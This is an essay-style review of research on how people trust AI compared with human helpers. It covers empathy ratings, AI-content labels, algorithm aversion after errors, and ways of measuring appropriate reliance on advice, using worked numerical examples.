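Wenger and colleagues let people choose who would comfort them, and labelled every reply truthfully. In their first study, 152 participants imagined themselves in 20 painful situations. For each one, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI" and read a reply from that source. They picked the human deck 57.1% of the time, but rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale for qualities such as empathy and making them feel cared for. They also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies.

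The size of the AI's advantage depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. In the first two studies, undergraduate research assistants wrote 40 replies each. In the third, the researchers used replies that earlier raters had found highly empathetic or that crisis responders had written. The AI's lead in empathy shrank from 0.83 points in the second study to 0.18 in the third, and participants picked the human deck 62.1% of the time. Human helpers differ widely in quality, as in the X-ray tasks, where people trusted an AI more than a novice but less than an expert.

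Participants rated only the replies they had chosen to see, which makes the ratings harder to interpret. They might have picked the AI mainly when a well-phrased message would be enough, and a person when no message would have helped much. Yin and colleagues used random assignment, which avoids this problem, and also found that the AI's text made people feel more heard.

People who choose the source whose replies they rate lower aren't necessarily making a mistake. They may value that another person took the trouble to answer, which a rating of the reply may not capture.

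### What disclosure changes

Sun and colleagues point out that rules such as the European Union's AI Act increasingly require labels on AI-generated content. The effect of telling people that an AI wrote something depends on what they would otherwise have assumed. If they would have thought a doctor or a friend wrote it, telling them an AI wrote it removes the extra trust that comes with that belief. Most of the experiments on health and empathy measured this effect by comparing an AI label with a human one.

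Disclosure may change much less if readers have no particular author in mind. The financial and fallacy experiments are better evidence on this because some of their participants saw no label, and in both the AI label had little effect compared with no label. However, people who read an unlabelled comment in 2026 may already suspect that an AI wrote it. An experiment would have to ask them who they thought wrote it to tell whether the label is harmless or only confirms a suspicion.

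*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. People rated a headline as less accurate and were less willing to share it when it was labelled as AI-generated, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. They assumed the label meant that an AI had done all the work, not that the headline was false.

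AI labels helped readers less with headlines than with faulty arguments. Readers who saw an AI label on comments were sceptical of the bad ones and fair to the good ones. With headlines, they also doubted true stories, and a label that makes people doubt everything equally doesn't help them decide what to believe. Readers can check an argument by thinking it through, but they usually can't tell from a headline alone whether it is true, so the label may be most of what they have to go on.

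Disclosure can also lower people's opinion of a text without making it less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Messages labelled as written by an AI were just as persuasive as those labelled as written by a human expert, although most participants believed the labels. Labelling mass-produced political messages would therefore do little to reduce their influence.

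This is consistent with algorithm appreciation. People who receive only a number have no argument to evaluate, so they must rely on what they think of its source, whereas a policy message contains reasons that people can find convincing whoever wrote them.

The label also had little effect on people's interest in using an AI. At the end of their second experiment, Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the service that had supposedly produced the medical answers. Of those who thought the answers came from doctors, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% for the AI and 22.9% for the two together. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Saving a link takes one click and doesn't commit anyone to following medical advice, so it shows curiosity more than trust. But people were still interested in trying the AI even though they had said they were less willing to follow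 its advice.

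## What happens to trust when the helper makes a mistake?

People who have watched an algorithm make forecasts are less willing to bet on it than people who haven't, even if they have also watched it beat a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported this in *Algorithm Aversion*, from five studies with 2,367 people. They give the example of a driver who takes a bad detour. The driver will probably shrug it off if the detour was their own idea, but might stop trusting a satnav that suggested it.

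### Betting on a model after seeing it work

In three of the studies, participants played a business school admissions officer. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast each one's later success as a percentile of the class. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers, a task that Logg and colleagues later used. A statistical model made forecasts from the same kinds of facts.

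In every study except Study 2, participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. In a practice round of 15 applicants or 10 states, one group saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, another made their own forecasts and saw the right answers, and a third did both. A control group skipped the practice. In Study 2, all participants saw both kinds of forecast. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus.

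| Study | Participants | Forecast | Human alternative | Model's average error | Human's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Student success | The participant | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles |
| 2 | 206 | Student success | The participant | 22.6 percentiles | 29.1 percentiles |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers | The participant | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers | The participant | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
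| 4 | 354 | Student success | Another person | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles |

The model forecast better than the humans in every study, though neither forecast student success well. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' results, compared with 0.16 for the humans' forecasts. For airline passengers, the correlations were 0.92 for the model and 0.69 for the humans.

In Studies 1, 3a and 3b, participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Seeing their own errors did not make them significantly less likely to bet on themselves. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and for 83% of them the model had the smaller average error. Yet this group was among the least likely to choose the model. In Study 3a, the drop among people who had seen the model do better could be due to chance, but Study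 3b repeated Study 3a with a larger sample and found a clear effect.

These studies compare trust in a machine with trust in oneself, so participants' self-confidence can affect the results. In Study 2, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easy target. They were more confident in their own forecasts than participants with stricter targets (3.20 compared with 2.67 on a five-point scale) and chose the model less often, although the two groups had about the same confidence in the model.

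### When the alternative is another person

Only Study 4 asked people to choose between the model and someone else. The researchers paired each participant with a person from Study 1 and showed the participant exactly what that person had seen. Participants then bet on either the model's forecasts or that person's.

Again, participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the other person. So pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation. It may be part of it, since people chose the model more often in Study 4 than in Study 1, though the two studies had different participants.

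In Study 4, seeing the model's forecasts lowered participants' confidence in the model by about 0.4 points on the five-point scale, and seeing the person's forecasts lowered their confidence in the person by about 0.2. In the studies where the human forecaster was the participant, confidence in the human did not drop significantly.

Some loss of confidence in the model was justified. Before seeing any forecasts, participants in Study 4 expected 53% of the model's forecasts and 45% of the person's to fall within five percentiles of the truth. The bonuses imply that the true figures were about 18% and 14%. Participants who saw only the model's forecasts estimated 38% for the model, still far too high but closer to the truth. Those who saw both estimated 43% for the model and 40% for the person. On average, they still didn't think the model was worse than the person, but they had become less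 willing to bet on it.

### Why a machine's errors might cost it more

Dietvorst and colleagues found little support for the idea that people accept a worse forecaster for the chance of a perfect forecast, because every group they asked thought the model was more likely than the human to get a forecast exactly right. Among participants in Study 3b who thought the model was more likely to do this than they were, 63% of those who had not seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

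The results fit somewhat better with the perfect automation schema, the idea that people expect automation to be nearly perfect and lose trust when it isn't. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while participants who had seen its forecasts expected 15. The true figure was 6. But people also expected too much of themselves. The control group thought they would get 17 states exactly right and those who had practised thought they would get 8, when the true figure was 2. Both estimates fell by about half, so the estimate for the model dropped by more states mainly because it started higher. Disappointed expectations also don't explain why people turned away from a model that they still rated above themselves.

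The type of error may matter too. A person who misses an obvious target will probably miss subtle ones too, and people may reason about machines in the same way. Madhavan and colleagues tested this in 2006 by varying whether an automated target-detection aid made its errors on easy or difficult cases. They concluded that errors on cases people find easy undermine trust.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected the same pattern with generative AI, but people's decisions did not show it. They showed 577 American adults how an AI tool handled ten written requests for diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing that a correct diagram would earn them 50 cents.

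The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents among participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents among those who had seen errors on hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' ratings of AI's expected usefulness slightly more than errors on hard ones.

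Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can tolerate an odd pattern of errors if they can see the pattern. The pattern was easy to see in their experiment because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and all the errors came at one end. Since the experiment had no human helper, it can't show whether errors on easy tasks harm trust in a machine more than trust in a person.

Another explanation is that people think humans learn from their mistakes and machines do not. Participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. But this would have been a poor reason to bet on the human, because the bet in the airline studies covered only one forecast, and nobody in the admissions studies received feedback during the ten forecasts that counted.

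In a 2021 experiment by Berger and colleagues, people who received bad advice reduced their reliance on an algorithm more than on a person, unless the algorithm could learn. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) describes the experiment.

People may also expect a machine's error to recur. A person can make a mistake because they are tired, whereas a fixed formula will give the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same facts. In one study by Longoni and colleagues, people attributed an algorithm's work to internal causes more than they did a person's work. This is consistent with the explanation, but it doesn't show that expecting errors to recur makes people abandon the machine. That expectation would also be a weak reason to abandon it in the forecasting studies, where the human's errors were larger on average and just as likely to recur in the next forecast.

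### Which method is the normal one

All these explanations concern beliefs about machines. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, propose that people are also harsher on whichever method is not the usual one. In most comparisons the human is the usual choice and the algorithm is the new one, so it is hard to separate harshness towards machines from harshness towards unusual methods.

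Two studies with 1,199 people looked at mistakes made by a person or an algorithm. In one, participants read about a college that used either an admissions officer or an algorithm to assess applications. The college had used this method for ten years, about 85% of colleges did the same, and colleges depended on it. Participants then read about a test of one of the two methods. The officer or the algorithm had to pick out the 30 applicants in a set of 100 who would fail to graduate, and missed 16 of the 30. The other study had the same structure but was about inspecting loudspeakers, and the person or algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty ones.

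Participants rated from 1 to 6 how serious and worrying the error was. They also recommended using either humans or algorithms for the next five years. The last two columns show how many recommended the method that had just made the error.

| Task and usual method | Seriousness, human error | Seriousness, algorithm error | Still recommended human | Still recommended algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
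| Admissions, human usual | 4.23 | 5.01 | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions, algorithm usual | 4.60 | 4.91 | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers, human usual | 4.68 | 5.36 | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithm usual | 4.93 | 5.16 | 7% | 31% |

When humans were the usual method, participants judged an algorithm's error much more harshly than a human's and rarely recommended the algorithm. When algorithms were usual, they still judged the algorithm's error as more serious, but the gap was less than half as large. They recommended humans and algorithms equally for admissions and favored algorithms for loudspeakers. People therefore seem to object to algorithmic errors in particular, but much of their reluctance to keep using an algorithm depends on its being the less familiar option.

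Preferring the usual method after an error can be sensible. Tariq and colleagues point out that replacing an established method may be expensive, and that participants may have assumed it was popular because it worked well. Participants also saw only one method tested, so they had to guess how the other would have done. The scenarios were hypothetical, and unlike in the forecasting studies, nobody lost money by choosing badly. Still, the results suggest that aversion after errors could fade for tasks where software becomes the normal choice.

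### When people and machines lose trust alike

A mistake doesn't always reduce people's trust in a machine more than their trust in a person. In the 2022 experiments by Rieger and colleagues, one obviously wrong recommendation had much the same effect on trust whether it came from an AI, a simpler program or an experienced colleague. In Study 4 by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, the human was another participant with no special skill, and both the human and the model were often wrong.

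In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues (2021) cite two earlier experiments, an investment task and a game about trust, in which people relied equally on humans and algorithms. Their own experiment shows how averages can hide large differences between individuals. Participants spent 24 rounds with each of four investment funds, two run by people and two by algorithms. In every round they predicted the fund's return, decided whether to invest, and then saw the result. The researchers matched each human manager with an algorithm whose gains and losses were almost identical.

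Some participants predicted lower returns from algorithms than from human managers, and others predicted the reverse. Some also required a higher predicted return from one kind of manager before they would invest, and this was unrelated to the difference in returns they predicted. A person could therefore expect the same performance from an algorithm and a human and still invest only with the human.

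This helps explain why most people in the forecasting studies who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. They may have wanted the model to be clearly better before they would use it. But Fenneman and colleagues found that participants who started with an algorithmic manager later required less of algorithms, which fits the idea that people are harsher on whatever seems new.

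### What people conclude from a single answer

Someone who sees a forecasting model make an error can reasonably expect similar errors, because the model does only one job. A language model does thousands of jobs, so its users have to decide what a wrong answer about chemistry implies about its ability to write a contract.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements using questions from 79 sets of test tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they changed nothing. When they did change their estimates, the researchers could partly predict the changes from the text of the questions.

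Wrong answers affected people more than right ones. The researchers trained a program on the judgements, and it predicted a 46% chance that someone would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey similarly found that when people used an automated aid to identify and manage faults in a simulated control task, the aid's failures affected trust more than its correct recommendations did. Neither team compared the machine with a person, and people may well treat a colleague's failures in the same way.

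Correct answers can also mislead people. In one case, participants saw Llama-2, a language model from Meta, correctly answer a question about consumption and saving, and became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong. In another case, the model kept track of players swapping positions in a football match but failed on an almost identical problem.

Vafa and colleagues also calculated how well people's expectations would match the answers of eight language models. GPT-4 scored best for someone willing to use a model when they were at least 50% sure it would be right. It scored worst for someone who needed to be 99% sure, because its successes made people too confident about other questions. But the eight models barely differed at that level, scoring between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation also used the program's predictions of people's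 beliefs, not the decisions of actual users.

### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge an AI partly by what humans find difficult. In their test, ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of 414 school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. How hard a problem was for people had almost no bearing on whether ChatGPT solved it.

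Other participants then predicted who would solve which problems. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants thought a randomly chosen person was about 6.5 points less likely to solve it, and ChatGPT about 3.2 points less likely. They therefore gave a problem's difficulty for people about half as much weight when predicting ChatGPT's performance as when predicting a person's, when they should have given it none. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed a problem that people find easy, and gained more when it solved one that people find hard.

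A worked example shows how this can mislead someone whose reasoning is otherwise sound. It uses success rates from another of their experiments, in which humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard problems.

Suppose a user believes that half of all helpers are able and half are weak. Able helpers solve 96% of easy problems and 42% of hard ones, and weak helpers solve 60% and 4%. These figures are invented, but they average out to the human rates of 78% and 23%. Now the AI solves a hard problem and fails an easy one. The user asks how likely each kind of helper was to do this:

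- able helper: 0.42 × 0.04 = 0.0168
- weak helper: 0.04 × 0.40 = 0.0160

The two are almost equal, so the user still thinks there is about a 50% chance that the AI is able. The same method gives what the user expects after seeing only one of the answers.

| What the user has seen | Expected success, easy problems | Expected success, hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 23% |
| AI solves a hard problem | 93% | 39% |
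| AI fails an easy problem | 63% | 7% |
| Both | 78% | 23% |
| *AI's true success rate* | *66%* | *66%* |

A user who has seen only the AI's success will give it easy problems that a person would do better. One who has seen only its failure won't give it the hard problems, although it is nearly three times as likely as a person to solve them. A user who has seen both will conclude that the AI is about as good as an average person at everything. Each conclusion follows logically from the false assumption that whatever is hard for people is hard for the AI.

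Participants in the experiment had 60 chances to give a problem to a human or the AI and see the result, but many still chose badly at the end. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of participants chose it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". With the humanlike AI, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% with the black box. An AI that seems human may therefore encourage people to judge it by human standards.

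*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, and still did after seeing evidence that they were not.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar pattern with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its wrong answers. All were equally useless, but only some were mistakes a person might make. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food, though neither helps. Trust fell 75% more after the less understandable mistakes. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen those mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

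This seems to conflict with the diagram experiment, in which easy errors hardly affected people's bids. But the parents saw only mistakes, with no obvious pattern, while the bidders had also seen successes and could tell which kind of diagram went wrong. A strange mistake may damage trust more when users can't predict where the next one will occur.

ChatGPT 3.5 is much weaker than the models of 2026, so its success rates are out of date. But the misjudgement can still arise with any system if the tasks that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for people.

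### Blaming other AI systems

People also generalize more from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one person's failure to other people, Longoni and colleagues found in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one study, participants read a news story about Arkansas cutting the home care of a woman with cerebral palsy from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm was to blame, and others that a person was. Participants then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

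In case people had simply expected more errors from algorithms, the researchers told everyone in a later study that between 35% and 40% of unemployment benefit calculations were wrong. The gap remained, at 5.44 for another algorithm and 4.77 for another person. Participants also thought that algorithms doing this work were more alike than people doing it (5.60 compared with 4.46), and this belief statistically accounted for most of the gap. Knowing more about AI made no difference, and people who worked or had trained in technology showed a similar gap.

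If people generalise because they think all algorithms are alike, telling them otherwise should stop them. When the researchers described the failed algorithm as one of a group with little in common, the gap disappeared. A general dislike of algorithms would not explain this result, because the researchers gave no information in the description about how good the algorithms were.

Whether the generalisation is a mistake depends on how much the systems have in common. American government agencies buy algorithms from different suppliers or build their own, so an error by an algorithm in Arkansas may be weak evidence about one in Kentucky. But if two chatbots run on the same language model, a fault in one is good evidence about the other. To tell these cases apart, users would need to know which products share a model, which a product's name often doesn't reveal.

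## How much reliance on a helper would be right?

People who rely more on an AI than on a person aren't necessarily biased, because the AI may be the better adviser. To tell whether they rely on either one too much or too little, researchers first have to work out how much reliance would be best.

### The best weight for a number

Suppose someone estimates a number and then sees an adviser's estimate. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent, so one's error gives no clue to the other's. The standard deviation of their errors measures how far each typically falls from the truth, and its square is the variance. If the final estimate gives the advice a weight of *w*, its error variance is

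(1 − *w*)² × own variance + *w*² × adviser's variance

This is smallest when

*w* = own variance ÷ (own variance + adviser's variance)

If the person and a human adviser both have a standard deviation of 10, the best weight for the adviser's advice is 100 ÷ (100 + 100) = 0.5. For an AI with a standard deviation of 5, it is 100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.8. Suppose the person gives the human's advice a weight of 0.35 and the AI's 0.45.

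| Adviser | Best weight | Typical error at best weight | Weight given | Typical error at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.5 | 7.1 | 0.35 | 7.4 |
| AI | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 5.9 |

This person relies more on the AI than on the human, but still relies too little on both. Underusing the AI adds about 1.5 to the typical error, compared with 0.3 for underusing the human. A researcher who saw only the two weights might wrongly conclude that the person relies too much on the AI.

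Using the formula requires knowing how accurate everyone is. *Effectiveness of Imperfect Weighting in Advice Taking*, a theoretical analysis, shows that weighting estimates by ability beats both averaging them and picking the better one, provided people judge the difference in ability correctly. Even a rough rule can help. Someone who wrongly thought the AI was only as good as themselves would give it a weight of 0.5, and their typical error would be 5.6, still better than 5.9.

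The best weight changes if the errors are correlated, for instance because the person and the adviser learned from the same sources. The covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, then enters the formula:

*w* = (own variance − covariance) ÷ (own variance + adviser's variance − 2 × covariance)

With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the equally accurate human is still 0.5, but the typical error rises from 7.1 to 8.7, so the advice helps less. For the AI, the covariance is 25 and the best weight becomes 75 ÷ 75 = 1. The person should then adopt the AI's estimate, because their own adds nothing. People don't seem to allow for correlation well. According to *Decision-making for a social world*, they overestimate how much they can learn from agreement between sources that aren't independent.

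### Counting objects in a jar

In *Seeing Things Differently*, Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025) compared the weight people give an adviser's estimate with the weight they should give it. They asked 275 people to estimate how many balls, discs or cylinders were in a jar, and showed them an adviser's estimate. They told 200 participants that the adviser was human and 75 that it was an AI, but the estimates always came from earlier participants. The adviser had often seen the jar from a different angle. Participants saw that view too, but without the objects.

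Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.38 or 0.39, depending on the objects, when they thought it came from a person, and between 0.46 and 0.49 when they thought it came from an AI. They gave it more weight when the adviser had the better view. Kumar and colleagues calculated the weight that would have brought each estimate closest to the true number. They found that participants gave the advice too little weight under both labels, but came closer to the best weight under the AI label.

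Since the advisers had done the same task about equally well, the best weight on their advice should average about 0.5. The false AI label therefore brought people closer to that weight, although it gave them no true information about the advice.

Underusing advice may also be more sensible in daily life than in the laboratory. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* says that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but that trusting others too readily can have very bad consequences outside an experiment. Participants may bring a habit of caution to the laboratory, which would help explain why they discount a stranger's estimate. The formula still correctly measures how much they lose in the task by doing so.

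### Two rates for yes-or-no decisions

Nobody can move halfway from "genuine" to "fake", so yes-or-no decisions need other measures. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates, which both require a first answer before the advice:

- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep a correct first answer against wrong advice.

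Both rates leave out cases where the advice matches a person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on themselves.

The same rates can be calculated for a human adviser. In this invented example, a participant judges 100 hotel reviews with a human adviser's help and another 100 with an AI's. The participant's first answers are right for 60 reviews in each set. The human's advice is right for 65 reviews and the AI's for 80.

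| | Human adviser | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right | 25 | 30 |
| Participant switches | 10 | 18 |
| **Rate of correct switching** | **40%** | **60%** |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Participant keeps first answer | 16 | 6 |
| **Rate of correct keeping** | **80%** | **60%** |
| Final answers right | 66 | 74 |

The participant follows more of the AI's advice than the human's, whether the advice is right or wrong. When they disagree with the helper, they follow 40% of the human's right advice and 20% of the human's wrong advice, compared with 60% and 40% for the AI. The gap is 20 points in both cases, so the participant separates good advice from bad about equally well, and following more of the AI's bad advice doesn't mean that its mistakes are harder for them to spot.

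In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged 16 hotel reviews with an AI's help. When the AI gave no explanations, participants switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and kept a correct answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time. These rates add up to about 100%, as they would if people decided at random whether to follow advice they disagreed with. Participants seem to have mostly stuck with their first answers whatever the quality of the advice, since they also kept them about 70% of the time when the advice was right. This casts doubt on the researchers' view that the 71.9% figure was a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

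Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if a person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. By this standard, the participant in the table relies appropriately on the human, because the participant got 66 answers right with the human's advice, more than the participant (60) or the human (65) got alone. The participant does not rely appropriately on the AI, because the participant got 74 right with its advice and the AI got 80 alone. The standard is harder to meet when the helper is better, so the participant fails it with the AI even though the AI's advice added 14 right answers and the human's added only 6.

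### Errors after right and wrong advice

In some experiments, people see the advice from the start, so they never give a first answer without it. Researchers can instead compare how often people err when the advice is wrong and when it is right, as Dzindolet and colleagues did with the soldier slides. If errors are more common after wrong advice, they call this overreliance.

The participant in the table made errors on 54% of reviews after wrong advice from the human and 23% after right advice. With the AI, the rates were 70% and 15%. By this measure, the participant overrelies on both, and more on the AI. But 10 of the 14 errors after wrong advice from the AI were already in the participant's first answers. The participant would also have got 80 reviews right instead of 74 by following the AI every time, so it would be odd to tell them to follow it less.

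Researchers haven't settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI. Ten counted any final answer that matched wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had given the same answer before seeing the advice. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed. Overreliance rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

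The overall share of advice that people follow is even less informative. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is correct two thirds of the time and a person who follows it two thirds of the time. Every decision is correct if the person overrules exactly the wrong recommendations, but only a third are correct if all the recommendations they overrule were correct.

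### Comparing people with an ideal user

Researchers who study alarms and diagnostic aids often use signal detection theory, which separately measures how well someone can tell whether a target is present and how readily they answer "present". The first, called sensitivity or d′, is the distance between the average evidence with and without a target, in standard deviations. If targets appear half the time and neither answer is favoured, a person with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time and an aid with a d′ of 3 is right 93%.

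When the user and the aid have independent evidence and the aid also reports its certainty, an ideal user can reach a d′ of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16, and be right 94% of the time. Such a user would nearly always follow the aid. Unlike the two rates, this standard accounts for how good the helper is.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) applied this approach to aids that were 93% reliable, comparing people's performance with seven statistical models of how two judgements might be combined. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) tested an aid with a d′ of 3 that gave only a verdict and a level of certainty. People did little better with it than the least efficient models predicted, and used its help much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's. This suggests that people waste more of a machine's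 help than of a person's. Distrust may not be the reason, however, since human partners can often explain their judgements and this aid couldn't.

People also waste more of an aid's help as the aid improves. In *Leaving money on the table* (2026), 127 people did a detection task with and without an aid. They never made the best possible use of it, and they fell furthest short when it was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Likewise, in the example with estimates, the person gave somewhat more weight to the AI than to the human, but the difference should have been much larger.

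### Too little reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

Someone can lose accuracy by following an AI too rarely, or by following it about often enough but in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure the two losses separately. They first work out how a perfectly rational person with the same information as the participant would choose between their own answer and the AI's, and then how well this rational person could do if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the participant did.

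In the hotel example, the participant and the AI disagree about 40 reviews. Suppose that 12 of these are of hotels in a city the participant knows well, and that the participant is right about 10 of the 12. The AI is right about the other 28. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The best policy is to follow the AI on those 28 reviews, or 70% of the disagreements. Together with the 50 reviews that both get right, this gives 88 right answers.
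2. The participant actually follows the AI on 22 reviews, or 55%, and gets 74 right.
3. Someone who also followed it 22 times, but never about the familiar city, would get 82 right.

The participant therefore loses 6 answers by relying on the AI too little (88 − 82) and 8 by relying on it in the wrong cases (82 − 74). Guo and colleagues call these *reliance loss* and *discrimination loss*. They divide each loss by the best policy's advantage over always following the better source, which is 88 − 80 = 8 here.

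Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little.

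In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even a perfectly rational person could hardly have improved on it. Experiments like that can't show much about how well people combine their own judgement with an AI's.

A third reanalysis used data from Fogliato and colleagues, who had asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some people made a prediction both before and after seeing an AI's prediction, and others only after. Those who answered first came closer to the ideal amount of reliance on the AI, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Asking for a first answer, as judge-advisor experiments do, therefore seems to change the reliance that researchers are trying to measure.

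The method covers only choices between two answers, not estimates that can fall in between. Guo and colleagues also calculated the ideal from the same answers they were judging, which can overstate how well a rational person could do, although a more cautious calculation supported their conclusions. They studied only AI advice, but the same method could compare an AI with a human adviser.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why it helps to consider the losses separately. In its experiment, explanations raised the share of decisions that counted as appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But there was no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. People overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

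### An AI that is worse than people have reason to think

All the measures so far except the ideal-user comparisons score people by whether the advice turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this "outcome-graded" reliance and argues against it. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. When unsure of an answer, the person should follow the AI, but in the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong, an outcome-graded measure counts this as overreliance. Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate if people follow the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would.

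This affects how to read many experiments, because researchers often make the AI wrong far more often than participants have reason to expect, so that there is enough wrong advice to study. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate, but chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, and didn't tell participants its accuracy. Without help, participants were correct about 55% of the time.

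The model was generally right 86% of the time. If its errors were independent of a participant's, someone who assumed that accuracy should have expected the AI to be right in about 83% of their disagreements, so following it would have been sensible. But with the advice participants actually got, the AI would be right in only about 45% of disagreements. Someone who always followed it would still count as overrelying every time they gave up a right answer.

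In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants in a lie-detection task overestimated the accuracy of low- and medium-quality AI systems but not of a high-quality one. They relied less on the two weaker systems when the researchers disclosed how accurate those systems were. Some of their reliance therefore came from overestimating the AI's accuracy, not from a refusal to think for themselves.

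The problem is more serious when an experiment compares an AI with a person. The students in the soldier experiments, for example, expected far fewer errors from the machine than from the person. If researchers make both advisers wrong half the time, people who act sensibly on such expectations will follow the machine's wrong advice more often than the person's.

Participants could still have noticed that the advice was poor, but how fair it is to expect this depends on how much they knew about the task. Someone who is right 55% of the time would disagree with an 86% accurate AI on about 46% of reviews, and with a 50% accurate one on 50%. That is a difference of less than one disagreement over 16 reviews, and Schemmer and colleagues gave feedback only on two practice reviews. But someone who is right 95% of the time would disagree with the better AI on about 3 of the 16 reviews and with the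 worse one on 8, so an expert who noticed nothing would have been careless.

People can also notice a single mistake if the advice is easy to check. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that says whether a maze has a way out and draws the route. Anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall, even if finding the route themselves would have taken much longer. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, an aid in a simulated control task gave perfect advice for several trials before it suddenly failed. Its record gave people a good reason to rely on it, so whether they were careless depends on what else they could see and how much effort checking would have taken.

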